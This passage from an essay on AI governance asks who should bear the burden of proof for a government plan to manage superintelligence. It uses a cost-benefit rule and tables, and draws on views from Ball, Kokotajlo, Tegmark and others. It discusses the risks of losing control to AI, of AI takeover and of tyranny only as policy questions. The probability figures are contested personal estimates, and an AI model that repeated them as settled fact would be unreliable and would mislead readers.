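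The reverse inference is just as bad, because complete uncertainty wouldn't show that AI will kill everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor avoid both mistakes by claiming only that the numbers are too weak to justify coercion. A defender of Cowen could add that nobody knows how a pause would turn out either, so uncertainty alone can't justify one.

The camps disagree about who bears the burden of proof partly because their forecasts are incompatible. In comments that Zvi quotes, Vitalik Buterin observes that critics call Plan A naive about governments but don't seem to think it naive to assume that superintelligence will go well by default. He considers Plan A naive too, but thinks that if superintelligence is coming in 2030, every other option is "naive squared".

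Ball fits this pattern less neatly. Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, reports that Ball thinks some form of superintelligence will very probably arrive within 20 years. But Ball told him that democratic governments should react to what their people want instead of acting ahead of them. So people can expect similar technology and still disagree about who has to prove what.

### Comparing the costs of being wrong

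Alexander concedes in Astral Codex Ten that the maxim "don't do it unless it's justified" does no work, because everyone who wants to stop a technology thinks their own case is justified. The AI Futures Project instead makes a comparison, calling Plan A the least bad plan it knows of. A simple rule makes the comparison explicit. A government should adopt a plan if:

(*p*₀ − *p*₁)*L* > *C* + *tT*

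Here *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the chances of catastrophe without and with the plan, and *L* is the loss from a catastrophe. *C* is the plan's ordinary cost, such as slower growth. The plan raises the chance of lasting tyranny by *t*, and *T* is the loss from that tyranny.

Suppose a catastrophe would cost 100 units, tyranny 50 and the plan itself 1. If the plan halves the risk of catastrophe, the rule becomes 50*p*₀ > 1 + 50*t*, or:

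*p*₀ > 0.02 + *t*

If the plan adds 3 percentage points to the chance of tyranny, it is worthwhile when the chance of catastrophe without it is above 5 percent. If it adds 20 points, that chance has to be above 22 percent. The answer also depends on how much of the risk the plan removes:

| Share of the risk removed | Lowest *p*₀ if *t* = 0 | Lowest *p*₀ if *t* = 3% | Lowest *p*₀ if *t* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
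| 80% | 1.3% | 3.1% | 14% |
| 50% | 2% | 5% | 22% |
| 25% | 4% | 10% | 44% |
| 10% | 10% | 25% | Never worthwhile |

Tabarrok's argument belongs in the bottom row. If nobody knows what to do with the extra time, a delay reduces the risk only a little, and only someone who already thinks the danger is large should want a delay.

Critics who call Plan A authoritarian expect something like the last column. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that they have the direction wrong, because he expects the plan to spread power. If he is right, *t* is negative. In the example, a plan that lowered the chance of tyranny by more than 2 points would be worthwhile even if AI posed no risk of catastrophe. But he also recalled that in one of the Plan A exercises that went badly, the AI systems were safe and the American president still became a dictator, then divided the world with Xi Jinping.

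For people with extreme estimates of *p*₀, the risk of tyranny hardly affects the answer. At Ball's estimate of 0.01 percent, a plan that removed the entire risk would save 0.01 units and lose at least 1. Kokotajlo thinks humanity is more likely than not to lose control if the race continues. If *p*₀ is 50 percent and *p*₁ is the 15 percent he gives for Plan A, the plan saves 35 units. The plan would then be worthwhile even if it raised the chance of tyranny by 67 percentage points.

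With more moderate estimates of extinction risk, the case for a plan depends on how much it raises the chance of tyranny. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent. Halving that risk would save 1.5 units, so a plan would be worthwhile only if it added less than 1 percentage point to the chance of tyranny.

Kokotajlo's estimate of a 15 percent risk under Plan A reflects his belief that AI is very hard to make safe. Someone who thinks it is easier should expect a lower risk both with Plan A and without a plan. So a person who puts the risk without a plan at 10 percent would be mistaken to compare that with Kokotajlo's 15 percent and conclude that Plan A makes things worse.

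Governments may also never adopt the plan. According to 80,000 Hours, the plan's designers put the chance that something like Plan A happens at 5 to 20 percent. If the risk of catastrophe is 50 percent without the plan and 15 percent with it, the overall risk is 43 to 48 percent.

These odds matter to campaigners, who can only make adoption more likely. Suppose a bad imitation of the plan would do 10 units of net harm. On Kokotajlo's figures, with *t* at 3 percent, Plan A has a net benefit of 32.5 units. A campaign that made Plan A 1 percentage point more likely would be worthwhile as long as it made the imitation less than 3.25 percentage points more likely. For someone who thinks the plan would cut the risk from 10 to 5 percent, the net benefit is only 2.5 units and the limit is 0.25 percentage points.

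### Ways to share the burden

Somebody still has to supply the numbers the rule needs. One proposal puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to take an irreversible step. A company would have to prove its case before releasing a superintelligence, but a government could impose a six-month pause without doing so. Tegmark argued for this distinction in the debate, saying that people could learn from their mistakes with fire and cars, but that even one mistake with hydrogen bombs is too many.

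It can be hard to know in advance what people will undo. In March 2011, after the Fukushima disaster, Germany shut its oldest reactors for what its government called a three-month moratorium. They never reopened, and the country closed its last reactors in 2023. A delay is also irreversible for anyone who dies waiting for a cure. The proposal works best for the last stage of Plan A, when people give AI systems powers they may be unable to take back, and there it puts a heavy burden on the planners themselves.

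The burden of proof could also fall on whoever controls the evidence. In 1863 an English court heard the case of a man who was hit by a barrel of flour as he walked past a warehouse in Liverpool. He couldn't show what had gone wrong inside. The judges reasoned that barrels don't normally fall out of warehouses unless someone has been careless, so it was up to the owner to explain. AI developers are in a similar position because they hold the training records and test results.

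This is a good reason to make developers prove facts about their own systems. By the same reasoning, governments that monitor data centres should have to prove that they aren't spying on users. But nobody holds the evidence about what a future superintelligence would do. A company that controls the evidence may also overlook the parts that count against it, as the Nimrod's safety case showed, so outsiders need to see the records and not just a summary.

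A third possibility is for the burden to grow with the size of the intervention. With the same values for catastrophe and tyranny, and invented costs for four measures, the rule gives these requirements:

| Measure | Cost *C* | Added chance of tyranny *t* | Cut in the risk of catastrophe needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies report serious incidents | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 points |
| Outsiders test models before release | 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.15 points |
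| Government limits computing power for research | 0.5 | 1% | 1 point |
| Governments adopt Plan A | 1 | 3% | 2.5 points |

People who disagree about Plan A could agree on the first two measures, which need little evidence. Ball told Tegmark he would be open to some guarantees from AI companies about how they test their models, depending on the details.

He worries that small measures will grow. If the Supreme Court had to vote on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, he would oppose the law but not fear the result, since he expects the justices to vote no every time. He would worry if unions and other interest groups joined the panel and began to ask about jobs. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that outside testing grows into a system that adds 20 percentage points to the chance of tyranny. To be justified, testing would then have to cut risk by 1.15 points instead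 of 0.15, which is more than the limit on computing power would have to cut it.

Legislators could reduce that chance by writing a single question into the law and requiring a new vote to add another. Tegmark said he would be very happy to start with one light requirement, that companies make a good quantitative case that a system won't overthrow the US government. Ball doubted that any leading company would release a model that seemed likely to do so. Tegmark replied that the makers of thalidomide wouldn't have sold it either if they had known what it did.
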